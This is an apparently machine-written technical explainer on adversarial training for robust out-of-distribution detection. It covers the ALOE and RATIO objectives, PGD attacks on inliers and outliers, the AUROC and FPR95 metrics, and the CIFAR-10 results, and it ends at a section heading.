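# Adversarial training on inliers and outliers together for robust out-of-distribution detection

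## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and how can a small perturbation fool it in two ways?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input resembles the data that a machine-learning model learned from. The task arises because a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, outputs one of those classes for every input, including inputs that belong to none of them. For example, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, will assign one of those classes to a photograph of a house number, often with high probability. A detector either accepts an input, and the system uses the predicted class, or rejects it, and the system does something more cautious, such as asking a person.

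Inliers are inputs from the distribution that the classifier learned. Outliers come from any other distribution and belong to none of the classifier's classes. A detector can raise a false alarm by rejecting an inlier, or miss an anomaly by accepting an outlier. Good detectors keep both errors fairly rare on ordinary images, but they do much worse when somebody deliberately alters the image by an amount too small for a person to notice. Years of work have not removed this weakness. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) still describe state-of-the-art detectors as highly susceptible to such attacks.

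### Confidence as a detection score

The simplest detectors take their score from the classifier itself. For an image x, the network's last layer produces one number fᵢ(x), a logit, for each class i. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

Fᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

The softmax function converts a classifier's logits into probabilities between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the first logit from 2 to 5 increases its probability to 0.98, because the exponential grows so fast. The largest probability is the confidence, S(x). With K classes, it cannot fall below 1/K, its value under a uniform prediction, where every class gets the same probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed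 confidence as a detection score. The detector accepts x if S(x) is above a threshold γ and rejects it otherwise. Later papers often call this score the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

A classifier's confidence is a poor estimate of the probability that it is right. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, its mean confidence was 91%. The score is still usable because real digits mostly get a higher one than noise, so a detector can use the order of the scores.

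The two usual measures of a detector depend only on the order of the scores. As a made-up example, suppose four inliers score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four outliers score 0.70, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random inlier gets a higher score than a random outlier. The eight images form sixteen inlier–outlier pairs. The inlier scores higher in fifteen of them and lower in one (0.60 against 0.70), so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 94%. *In or Out?* (2023), a paper on how to evaluate detectors, counts a tie as half a win. A detector that scores at random gets 50%, and a value well under 50% means that the detector mostly ranks outliers above inliers.

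FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of inliers. With only four inliers, the detector must accept all of them to reach 95%, so the threshold has to sit just under 0.60. One of the four outliers, at 0.70, is then accepted, so FPR95 is 25%. Here a single low-scoring inlier sets the threshold, which is why FPR95 can look bad while AUROC looks good.

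Papers define FPR95 differently. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) defines it as the share of inliers wrongly flagged as outliers when the detector catches 95% of outliers. The ALOE paper reverses the roles of inliers and outliers, so the two papers' FPR95 values are not comparable. AUROC is the same under either convention.

### The stop sign and the mailbox

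*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the training method ALOE, illustrates the two errors with a system that recognises traffic signs. In an outlier attack, someone adds a small perturbation to an image of a mailbox so that the detector accepts it. The classifier then has to assign the image to one of its known classes, perhaps "stop sign", and the system takes a wrong action. In an inlier attack, someone perturbs an image of a real stop sign so that the detector rejects it, and the system fails to stop. Earlier work on robust detection had mostly dealt with outlier attacks, and Chen and colleagues believed they were the first to consider inlier attacks as well.

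Their formal statement of the problem puts both errors into one quantity. Let G(x) be 1 if the detector accepts x and 0 if it rejects it, and let Ω(x) be the set of perturbations δ that leave the meaning of x unchanged. The robust detection error is

½ · E_inliers { max over δ in Ω(x) of 1{G(x+δ) = 0} } + ½ · E_outliers { max over δ in Ω(x) of 1{G(x+δ) = 1} }

Here E is an average over images of the given kind, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. Without the two maxima, this is the ordinary detection error when inliers and outliers are equally likely. With the threshold at 0.65, the eight images above give an ordinary error of 25%, because one inlier in four falls below the threshold and one outlier in four lies above it. The maxima make the test much stricter, since an inlier at 0.90 now counts as an error if any one of a huge number of allowed perturbations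 takes its confidence below 0.65. Ω(x) contains only changes that preserve meaning, so a perturbed mailbox is still a mailbox, and the detector should still reject it.

For comparison, a detector that accepts every input has a robust error of exactly 50%, because it classifies every inlier correctly and every outlier incorrectly, however the pixels are perturbed.

An attack on both inliers and outliers is harder to withstand than an attack on only one of them. Suppose an inlier scores 0.90, an outlier scores 0.50, and an attack can move any score by 0.25. If the attack moves only the inlier, its score falls to 0.65 and it still ranks above the outlier. If the attack moves both, the outlier rises to 0.75 and the order flips. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) repeats a remark from earlier work that attacking both in effect doubles the attacker's budget. Results under one-sided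 and two-sided attacks therefore should not be ranked together.

### How an attacker finds the perturbation

A computer cannot check whether a change preserves meaning, so researchers replace Ω(x) with a ball, the set of all perturbations up to a fixed size ε, called the radius. How size is measured depends on the norm. The l∞ norm (read "l-infinity") of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel value. Chen and colleagues use this norm with pixel values between 0 and 1, and require x+δ to remain a valid image. Their default radius of 1/255 is one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, so each colour value of each pixel may go up or down by at most one level.

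The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020), which introduced the training method RATIO, uses this norm. It limits the total change but lets the attacker choose how to distribute it. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. An l2 radius of 1 would allow one value to change from 0 to 1 if the others stayed fixed, or all of them to change by about 4.6/255 each. A perturbation within an l∞ radius of 1/255 has an l2 norm of at most 0.22.

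Nobody can try every point in such a ball, so the standard method is to search it with projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the basis of both attack and defence. PGD needs access to the network's weights and a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. For the l∞ ball, it runs as follows.

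1. Start at a random point inside the ball around the image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, ignoring how steep the slope is.
4. Project the result back into the ball: wherever a value has moved more than ε from the original, set it to the nearest permitted value, and keep everything within the valid pixel range.
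5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

For an l∞ ball, each round computes xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ))), where L is the loss, α is the step size and Π is the projection. The usual l2 version scales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking its sign, and its projection shrinks any perturbation that is too long. An attacker who wants to lower the loss subtracts the step instead of adding it.

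PGD can get stuck at a point that is only locally the worst. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images. The final losses clustered tightly with no high outliers, which led them to conjecture that no gradient-based method would do much better. This is evidence about the networks they examined, not a proof, so a failed search does not show that the ball contains no successful attack. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the error they measure with such attacks as a lower bound on the true robust detection error.

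What remains is to choose the loss. For detectors that use confidence, Chen and colleagues choose a different one for each side, and their attack makes it as small as possible:

- for an inlier, the cross-entropy between the prediction and the uniform distribution, −(1/K) Σᵢ log Fᵢ(x′);
- for an outlier, the entropy of the prediction, −Σᵢ Fᵢ(x′) log Fᵢ(x′).

Here x′ is the perturbed image. The inlier loss reaches its minimum, log K, exactly when all classes have equal probability, so minimizing it flattens the prediction and lowers confidence towards 1/K. Entropy is highest, also log K, for that same flat prediction and zero when one class has all the probability, so minimizing entropy sharpens the prediction and raises confidence.

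Suppose a classifier with ten classes assigns 0.91 to one class and 0.01 to each of the other nine. If the image is an inlier, its loss starts at about 4.15, and the attack lowers it toward 2.30, the value for a flat prediction. If the image is an outlier with a flat prediction, its loss is the entropy, which starts at 2.30, and the attack lowers it toward zero. The entropy of the 0.91 prediction is 0.50. Neither loss uses the correct label, and a confident prediction for any class is enough to get the outlier accepted.

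Suppose the attack changes the scores of the four inliers in the worked example to 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.35, and those of the outliers to 0.97, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.40. The inlier then scores higher than the outlier in only three of the sixteen pairs, so AUROC is 19%. A threshold low enough to accept all four inliers, below 0.35, also accepts every outlier, so FPR95 is 100%.

### Attacks on the predicted class are a different thing

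The better-known kind of adversarial example makes a classifier assign the wrong class to an image, and the classifier's confidence can stay as high as before. If the network labels a stop sign "speed limit" with probability 0.97, the classifier has failed seriously, but the detector correctly accepts the image because it still shows a traffic sign. An inlier attack on the detector can instead leave "stop sign" as the most probable class at 0.30 and spread the remaining probability over the other classes, so that the detector rejects an image the classifier labeled correctly. The better-known kind of attack is not defined for outliers, because an outlier such as a mailbox has no correct class.

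Chen and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 images within a radius of 1/255 to change their predicted class, then passed the results to nine detectors, each with its threshold set to accept 95% of inliers. The detectors rejected between 4% and 13% of the attacked images, compared with 5% of ordinary inliers, so the two groups had similar scores.

The difference also matters when testing a defence. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) attacked CIFAR-10 inliers in both ways to test OSAD, a defence whose original evaluation had attacked only the classifier. The attack on the classifier cut accuracy to 41.9% and left the AUROC at 81.3%. The attack on the detector left accuracy at 77.7% and cut the AUROC to 54.4%, close to chance. An evaluation that attacks only the classifier is therefore likely to overstate how robust the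 detector is.

### Two older remedies, and the gap each leaves

Outlier exposure (OE) trains the classifier to be unsure about outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues add a second term to the usual training loss, which encourages a high probability for the correct class of each inlier. The added term, weighted by λ, is the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution on auxiliary outliers, which are training images that don't overlap with the test outliers. For CIFAR-10 they drew these from 80 Million Tiny Images, after removing every picture that also appears in CIFAR. The average AUROC over their test outliers rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. A house-number classifier trained with only natural photographs as outliers could also detect emojis. But OE constrains the network's output only at the auxiliary images themselves, not at other points in the balls around them, and its training on inliers is ordinary.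 On CIFAR-10, averaged over six sets of test outliers, Chen and colleagues found that the FPR95 of OE rises from 4.47% to 99.99% under a ten-step attack with radius 1/255 on both inliers and outliers.

That figure combines the effects of both attacks. The inlier attack lowers the threshold, while the outlier attack raises the scores that must stay below it. Either attack alone could cause much of the damage.

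Ordinary adversarial training (AT) closes part of the gap. Mądry and colleagues replace each training image with the worst version that PGD can find in its ball, then update the network to label that version correctly. Training therefore chooses network weights that minimize the maximum loss over perturbations. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack with l∞ radius 8/255. An ordinarily trained network of the same design classified 95.2% of clean images correctly. These figures are from 2017, but the method still lowers clean accuracy.

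Adversarial training helps against the inlier attack on a detector. The loss on an inlier is −log of the probability of the correct class. If that loss stays below 0.1 everywhere in the ball, the probability of the correct class, and therefore the confidence, stays above e^(−0.1), about 0.90. In practice, the loss on many images is far higher than 0.1, so the protection is partial.

Adversarial training on inliers alone does nothing to lower the network's confidence on outliers, attacked or not. On CIFAR-10, Augustin and colleagues found that a network adversarially trained with an l2 radius of 0.5 had an AUROC of 88.9% on unperturbed images, compared with 94.2% for a plainly trained one. When they attacked only the outliers, within an l2 radius of 1, the adversarially trained network's AUROC fell to 57.4%. The test is somewhat harsh because its radius was twice the training radius, but the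 training perturbed only inliers and so gave no guarantee for outliers anyway. Outlier exposure adds outliers to training but doesn't search for the worst perturbation. The joint objective of ALOE and RATIO runs that search on both inliers and outliers.

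## What exactly do ALOE and RATIO train the network to do?

ALOE and RATIO train a network to give the correct class a high probability everywhere in a small ball around each training inlier. At the same time, they train it to give every class the same probability everywhere in a small ball around each auxiliary outlier. ALOE (Chen and colleagues) and RATIO (Augustin and colleagues) both appeared online in March 2020. Their objectives have the same form, but the methods differ in the norm and radii of the balls and in the training recipe.

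### Where the outlier term comes from

The inlier half of the joint objective is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, unchanged. The outlier half comes from adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), which Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf proposed in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (2019). They had proved that, under mild conditions, ReLU networks, the most common kind, give confidence close to 1 to almost any input scaled up far enough, however little it resembles the training data.

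ACET keeps ordinary training on inliers and adds a term for attacked outliers:

E_inliers { −log F(x)_y } + λ · E_outliers { max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε_o of log S(x+δ) }

Here F(x)_y is the probability of the correct class y, and S is the confidence. For each outlier, PGD searches the ball for the point with the highest confidence, and the weight update then lowers the confidence there. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf used smoothed random noise as outliers. Later versions of ACET use photographs, which work much better, and replace log S with the outlier exposure loss, which is the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution.

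ACET's inlier term contains only clean images, so the network isn't trained to resist small perturbations that flatten its prediction on an inlier, such as a real stop sign. Replacing that term with its adversarial version gives the joint objective.

### The joint objective, symbol by symbol

Both methods choose the weights θ that minimise

E_(x,y) from D_in { max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε_i of −log F_θ(x+δ)_y }
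+ λ · E_x from D_out { max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε_o of −(1/K) Σₖ log F_θ(x+δ)ₖ }

- D_in is the labelled training set, and each draw from it gives an image x and its correct class y.
- D_out is the set of auxiliary outliers, which have no labels.
- F_θ(x+δ)ₖ is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to class k at the perturbed image, and K is the number of classes.
- δ is the perturbation. Its size may not exceed the inlier radius ε_i or the outlier radius ε_o, and x+δ must still be a valid image.
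- λ is the outlier weight, which Chen and colleagues fix at 0.5.

The norm ‖δ‖ is l∞ in ALOE and l2 in RATIO. ALOE uses the same radius for both kinds of image (ε_i = ε_o), while RATIO sets the two radii separately.

Chen and colleagues describe the outlier search as maximising the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) from the uniform distribution, but their formula uses the cross-entropy. The two quantities differ by the constant log K, so the same perturbation maximises both.

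Several older methods are special cases, which a reader can recover by setting one or more of the three numbers to zero.

| Method | Inlier radius ε_i | Outlier weight λ | Outlier radius ε_o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 0 | – |
| Adversarial training (AT) | above 0 | 0 | – |
| Outlier exposure (OE) | 0 | above 0 | 0 |
| AOE | above 0 | above 0 | 0 |
| ACET | 0 | above 0 | above 0 |
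| ALOE and RATIO | above 0 | above 0 | above 0 |

AOE, adversarial learning with outlier exposure, is a variant that Chen and colleagues built for comparison. It attacks the inliers and leaves the outliers clean. In their released training script, one switch adds outliers, another turns on the attack, and a third restricts the attack to inliers. The commands in the README cover every row of the table except ACET, which is also missing from the baselines in the ALOE paper. Their experiments therefore separate the effect of attacking outliers from the effect of merely including them, but only for a network that already trains on attacked inliers.

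### What a low loss says about confidence

The detector uses the network's confidence, not its training loss, so it matters how tightly a low loss constrains confidence at the worst point in the ball.

For inliers, loss and confidence are linked as in ordinary adversarial training. If the loss stays below log 2 (about 0.69) everywhere in the ball, the confidence stays above 0.50 there.

The outlier side takes one more step. Fix the largest probability at p. The cross-entropy to the uniform distribution is then lowest when the other K−1 classes share the remaining 1−p equally, and its value is

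−(1/K) · [ log p + (K−1) · log((1−p)/(K−1)) ]

This number rises as p rises above 1/K, so a cap on the loss is also a cap on the confidence. With ten classes:

| Outlier loss stays below | Confidence stays below about |
|---|---|
| 2.34 | 0.20 |
| 2.42 | 0.30 |
| 2.67 | 0.50 |
| 4.15 | 0.91 |

The lowest possible outlier loss is log 10, or 2.30. Confidence can double from 0.10 to 0.20 while the loss rises by less than 0.04, so an attacker may still be able to raise confidence somewhat even when the outlier loss is near this minimum.

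If an inlier's loss stays below 0.69 throughout its ball and an outlier's loss stays below 2.67 throughout its own, the inlier's confidence stays above 0.50 and the outlier's stays below it. No attack inside those balls can then reverse their order, even if it perturbs both images. If this held for every inlier-outlier pair in the test set, the worst-case AUROC would be 100%. It holds for some pairs and fails for others, and a PGD search cannot verify that it holds.

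The training objective constrains the detector only on auxiliary outliers, which come from a different distribution than the outliers at test time. Chen and colleagues argue that training on perturbed auxiliary outliers still helps with unseen ones, provided the two distributions have a small divergence with respect to the detectors under consideration. In a simplified version of the argument, let e_aux(G) be the share of auxiliary outliers that an attacker can get past a detector G, and let e_test(G) be the same share of test outliers. The robust detection error on the test outliers equals the robust error on the auxiliary ones plus ½ · (e_test(G) − e_aux(G)). The largest size of the difference in brackets, over all the detectors that training might produce, acts as the divergence and limits how far apart the two errors can be.

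Suppose an attacker succeeds on 10% of inliers and 10% of auxiliary outliers, and no detector in the family does more than 20 percentage points worse on the test outliers than on the auxiliary ones. The robust error at test time is then at most ½(10 + 10) + ½ · 20, or 20%. The weak point is the assumed maximum gap of 20 points, which depends on outliers not seen during training. This reasoning therefore shows why auxiliary outliers can help, but it can't be used to calculate an error bound for a deployed detector.

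### One training step

Each update of the weights goes through the same routine.

1. Draw a batch of labelled inliers and a batch of auxiliary outliers.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each inlier, looking within ε_i for the perturbation that makes the correct class least probable.
3. With the weights still fixed, run PGD on each outlier, looking within ε_o for the perturbation that takes the prediction furthest from uniform.
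4. Feed the perturbed images through the network, compute the inlier loss and the outlier loss, multiply the outlier loss by λ and add the two.
5. Treat the perturbations as constants, compute the gradient of the total with respect to the weights, and move the weights a small distance against it.

ALOE and RATIO search for new perturbations for every batch, because each update changes the network and the old perturbations may no longer raise its loss.

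Step 5 may look suspicious because the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justified it with Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient of a maximum is the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. The theorem requires a smooth function and an exact maximum. Neural networks are not quite smooth and PGD is approximate, so the theorem supports the procedure but does not guarantee that it is correct.

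In a ten-class example, the network gives the correct class of a clean inlier a probability of 0.91, so the loss is −log 0.91, or 0.09. PGD finds a perturbation that lowers this probability to 0.40 and raises the loss to 0.92. On a clean outlier, the prediction is uniform and the loss is 2.30. PGD finds a perturbation that moves the prediction to 0.91 on one class and 0.01 on each of the others, which raises the loss to 4.15.

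With λ = 0.5, the total loss is 0.09 + 0.5 × 2.30, or 1.25, on the clean images and 0.92 + 0.5 × 4.15, or 2.99, on the attacked images. The total can't fall below 0.5 × 2.30, or 1.15, because the loss on an outlier is log 10 even when the prediction is perfect. This minimum doesn't affect training, which depends only on how the loss changes.

For both inliers and outliers, the derivative of the loss with respect to a class's logit is the predicted probability minus the target probability. An inlier's target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Suppose the network gives an attacked inlier a probability of 0.40 for the correct class, 0.52 for one rival and 0.01 for each of the other eight. The derivatives are then −0.60, +0.52 and +0.01, respectively. Training pushes each logit in the direction opposite to its derivative, so it mostly raises the correct logit and lowers the rival's.

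The outlier's target is 0.1 for every class. The derivatives of its loss with respect to the logits are +0.81 for the class that the attack raised and −0.09 for each of the others, and λ halves them. Training therefore lowers the dominant logit and raises the other nine a little. If the prediction on the attacked outlier were already uniform, every derivative would be zero and the image would not affect the update.

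### The attack in training is not the attack at test time

For inliers, the search in step 2 maximises the classification loss, so it looks for the point where the correct class has the lowest probability. The inlier attack at test time instead tries to fool the detector by looking for the point where the whole prediction is as flat as possible. Suppose the ball around one inlier contains three points with these predictions, and the detector accepts anything with confidence above 0.50.

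| Prediction at the perturbed inlier | Classification loss | Confidence | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 on the correct class, about 0.08 on each other class | 1.20 | 0.30 | rejects |
| 0.10 on every class | 2.30 | 0.10 | rejects |
| 0.02 on the correct class, 0.90 on one wrong class, 0.01 on each other class | 3.91 | 0.90 | accepts |

A successful search in training returns the last point, which has the highest loss. The classifier is badly wrong there, but the detector correctly accepts the image as an inlier. An attacker who wants a false alarm would instead pick the point with the uniform prediction, where training does not directly correct the network.

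This does less damage than it might seem to, because a low classification loss throughout the ball still keeps the confidence high throughout the ball. Also, if a ball contains both a right and a wrong prediction, then somewhere between them two classes must tie for the highest probability, and the confidence there can't exceed 0.50. Training that removes the wrong predictions removes those ties as well. This second argument doesn't cover an inlier that the network gets confidently wrong throughout the ball, since there need be no tie there.

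The detector can reject an image that the network classifies correctly, as the 0.30 prediction in the table shows. It would do so even if the network classified that image correctly everywhere in the ball, which would count as a success for robust accuracy. Adversarial training on inliers therefore protects a confidence-based detector much better when it makes the classification loss very low than when it barely keeps the correct class the most probable.

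On outliers the two searches are more alike, since both start from a flat prediction and move away from it, but they can still end in different places. The training loss, cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, becomes very large when any class gets a probability near zero. A prediction of nearly 0.5 on each of two classes, with a millionth on each of the other eight, gives a loss of about 11.2, while a prediction of 0.91 on one class and 0.01 on each of the others gives 4.15. Of these two, PGD in training would end at the even split, whose confidence is only 0.50, because it maximises this loss. The test-time attack minimises entropy, so it would end at the prediction with confidence 0.91. ACET's original loss, log S, did not have this discrepancy because it was the log of the detector's own score.

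ALOE and RATIO train on the classification loss, even though the aim is detection, because the system also uses the network's predicted class for any image the detector accepts. RATIO in particular also aims for a classifier that resists ordinary adversarial examples. A loss that contains the correct label serves both detection and classification, though it does not match the detector exactly.

### The two recipes

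The objective leaves a good deal open, and the two groups filled it in differently.

| | ALOE | RATIO |
|---|---|---|
| Network | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
| Norm | l∞ | l2 |
| Inliers per update | 64 | 128 |
| Auxiliary outliers per update | 128 | 128 |
| Loss in the inlier search | cross-entropy | logit margin |
| PGD steps on inliers | 2 at radius 1/255 | 7 |
| PGD steps on outliers | 2 at radius 1/255 | 20 to 40 |

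DenseNet and ResNet50 are both convolutional networks, the standard design for image classification at the time. Chen and colleagues train theirs with a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and falls along a cosine curve. They train for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100, and for 10 epochs on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The number of updates is similar, about 78,000 for each CIFAR set and 67,000 for GTSRB, because they add rotated, shifted and distorted copies to GTSRB until each class has 10,000 images. This gives GTSRB 430,000 training images, compared with 50,000 for each CIFAR set.

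ALOE's searches during training are short. Each PGD step moves every pixel value by 1/255, one brightness level, and the search takes ⌊255ε + 1⌋ steps, which is 2 at the default radius of 1/255 and 5 at 4/255. The search starts at a random point in the ball, so in the worst case a pixel value starts at one end of its range and the damaging value is at the other end, 2ε away. Two steps can cover the two levels between them at radius 1/255, but five steps can't cover the eight levels at 4/255. The test-time attack in the same paper always takes ten steps, enough to cross the ball at every radius tested, so at the larger radii the network faces a more thorough search at test time than in training.

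RATIO's inlier search uses a different loss, the logit margin, which is the largest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the correct class. The margin is negative when the network is right and positive when it is wrong. Cross-entropy's gradient becomes tiny once the correct class has a probability close to 1, whereas the margin changes at the same rate however confident the network is, which is why attacks often use it. The margin does not reduce the mismatch with the detector, because a large margin also means a confident wrong answer.

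Augustin and colleagues spend at least 20 steps on each outlier, about three times as many as on each inlier, probably because the outlier search starts where the gradient is very small. Training makes predictions on outliers nearly uniform, and the gradient of the outlier loss is zero at a uniform prediction. PGD can rescale a small gradient to a useful length, but the direction of a nearly vanishing gradient is a poor guide to where the confident points are. RATIO's outlier radius is also larger than its inlier radius, so the search has a larger region to cover.

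The meaning of λ in ALOE depends on whether the training code sums or averages the losses in each batch. Chen and colleagues write the objective as a sum over all inliers plus λ times a sum over all auxiliary outliers, but in practice training uses batches. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 inliers, and its outliers come from the roughly 80 million images that outlier exposure also uses. Taken literally, the objective with λ = 0.5 would therefore give the outlier part about 800 times the weight of the inlier part.

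With 64 inliers and 128 outliers, the relative weight of the two sides depends on whether the program sums or averages the losses. If it sums them, the factor of 0.5 offsets the larger outlier batch and the two sides carry equal weight. If it averages each batch separately, the outlier side carries half the weight of the inlier side, and one outlier image counts a quarter as much as one inlier image. ALOE probably averages, because its README credits part of the code to the outlier-exposure project, whose training script averages each batch separately. Anyone reproducing ALOE should settle this before comparing values of λ. RATIO's batches are equal in size, so the relative weight is the same either way.

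### What the training costs

Almost all the extra computation in the joint objective comes from the searches for adversarial perturbations. It can be measured in gradient passes, each of which sends one image forward through the network and the gradient back. Ordinary training needs one pass per inlier. Each PGD step adds one pass for the image it attacks, and each auxiliary outlier needs its own passes.

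At radius 1/255, ALOE runs two search passes and one training pass on every image. An update has 192 images, 64 of them inliers, so it takes 576 passes, or nine per inlier. Outlier exposure alone and adversarial training alone each take three passes per inlier, and AOE takes five. At radius 4/255, ALOE uses five search steps, which raises its total to 18 passes per inlier.

RATIO takes far more computation. Each inlier takes 7 search passes and 1 training pass, and the outlier paired with it takes 21 to 41 passes. The total is 29 to 49 passes per inlier, 72% to 84% of them for the outlier, compared with 8 for adversarial training with the same inlier search. An ACET network with the same outlier search would take 22 to 42, so adding inlier robustness to ACET takes only 7 more passes.

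These are estimates from the recipes, not measured times. They leave out the time spent loading images, and a pass through a ResNet50 does not take the same time as a pass through a DenseNet. For ALOE on CIFAR-10, 100 epochs come to 45 million passes instead of 5 million. The network sees each inlier 100 times but only 10 million auxiliary outliers in total, so most of the 80 million available images never appear in training.

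## How well does ALOE resist attacks on both sides?

On CIFAR-10, ALOE performs well against the attack it was designed for. When PGD perturbs both inliers and outliers within a radius of 1/255, ALOE achieves an AUROC of 91%, compared with 10% for a plainly trained network. ALOE does even better on traffic signs but much worse on CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues measured all of this with their own attack, which is mild by later standards, and their AUROC for ALOE on CIFAR-10 falls to about 76% at a radius of 4/255.

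### The test

Chen and colleagues used three inlier datasets, GTSRB (the traffic signs), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and drew the auxiliary outliers for all three from 80 Million Tiny Images. A few months after ALOE appeared, MIT permanently withdrew that collection because its labels included racist and misogynistic terms, as Fox News' *MIT pulls massive AI dataset over racist, misogynistic content* (2020) reported. Anyone repeating the experiment now has to use a substitute, which may well change the results.

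Each inlier dataset has six test outlier datasets. For the CIFAR datasets, these are house numbers (SVHN), close-ups of textures, scenes from Places365, shrunken scenes from iSUN, and two versions of the scene dataset LSUN, one cropped to a small patch and one shrunk. For GTSRB, CIFAR-10 photographs replace the house numbers. Each figure below is an average over the six outlier datasets unless the text names one.

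The attack is the one described earlier, with ten PGD steps and a radius of 1/255, an eighth of the radius Mądry and colleagues used to test their CIFAR-10 network. In this section, worst-case AUROC and worst-case FPR95 are the values after this attack on both sides.

Chen and colleagues ran every experiment once, with a fixed random seed. Their results therefore don't show how much a figure would change if they trained the same network again, so a gap of about one point between two training methods is weak evidence that one is better.

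### What each part of the training adds on CIFAR-10

Some of the comparisons involve ODIN, a detector from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, which rescales the confidence of an already trained network and slightly alters each image before scoring it. ODIN divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax. Chen and colleagues set T to 1000, where the score is very nearly

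(1/K) · (1 + (largest logit − average logit) / T)

so the detector in effect ranks images by how far the top logit stands above the average. Before scoring, ODIN also moves every pixel value a tiny distance in the direction that raises the score. Liang and colleagues found that this step tends to raise inliers more than outliers. On CIFAR-10 the step is 0.0014, about a third of one brightness level, and Chen and colleagues tuned it on random noise so as not to peek at the test outliers.

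In the table, all values are percentages, and the attack perturbs both inliers and outliers.

| Method | Inliers in training | Auxiliary outliers in training | Clean AUROC | Clean FPR95 | Worst-case AUROC | Worst-case FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | clean | none | 91.61 | 51.67 | 10.34 | 99.98 |
| OE | clean | clean | 98.54 | 4.47 | 25.13 | 99.99 |
| OE+ODIN | clean | clean | 98.55 | 4.17 | 34.29 | 99.02 |
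| ADV | attacked | none | 87.23 | 66.99 | 66.73 | 98.44 |
| AOE | attacked | clean | 97.76 | 10.46 | 78.39 | 88.91 |
| ALOE | attacked | attacked | 98.34 | 5.47 | 91.26 | 53.99 |
| ALOE+ODIN | attacked | attacked | 98.55 | 4.48 | 92.69 | 41.59 |

MSP here means plain training with confidence as the score, and ADV is adversarial training on inliers alone.

Attacks reduced the plain network's AUROC to 10.34% in the worst case when confidence was the score, and they also weakened a detector that uses a different score. Chen and colleagues found that the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from the typical features of each class, fell from 88.53% to 32.54%.

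Training on attacked inliers (ADV) raises AUROC by 56 points over the plain network, by far the largest gain. But the detector isn't usable, because its worst-case FPR95 is still 98.44%.

ADV also makes detection on clean images worse than plain training does, with an AUROC of 87.23% against 91.61%. Part of the reason may be that adversarially trained networks are much less overconfident than ordinary ones, even on clean images, as *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) found across many such networks. Lower overconfidence makes predicted probabilities more reliable, but a detector needs a gap between the scores of inliers and outliers, and a network that has become less sure of its inliers can lose some of that gap.

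Adding clean auxiliary outliers (AOE) restores most of the detection performance lost on clean images, lowering FPR95 from 66.99% to 10.46%. The gain is smaller under attack, where AUROC rises by about 12 points but the worst-case FPR95 only falls to 88.91%.

ALOE differs from AOE only in that it also attacks the auxiliary outliers. This adds another 13 points of AUROC and is the first change to reduce the worst-case FPR95 by much, from 88.91% to 53.99%. AUROC improves on all six sets of test outliers, by between 8 points (cropped LSUN) and 21 points (textures). All six comparisons use the same two networks, so they don't replace repeated training runs, but a gap this large and consistent is unlikely to be due to the random seed. On clean CIFAR-10 images, ALOE does slightly better than AOE and almost as well as OE.

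On clean images, OE and ALOE are about equally good at telling CIFAR-10 from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, with AUROCs of 98.55% and 98.62%. Under attack, OE's AUROC falls to 19.47% and ALOE's to 91.74%. Chen and colleagues plotted OE's scores and found that the attack had lowered the confidence on inliers and raised the confidence on house numbers towards 1, so that the two groups had roughly swapped places.

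The gain from each part depends on the order in which the parts are added. Clean outliers add about 15 points of worst-case AUROC to a plain network and 12 to an adversarially trained one. Attacking the outliers adds 13 points, but because the comparison omits ACET, this gain was measured only on a network that already resists inlier attacks.

### What the 58.4% improvement refers to

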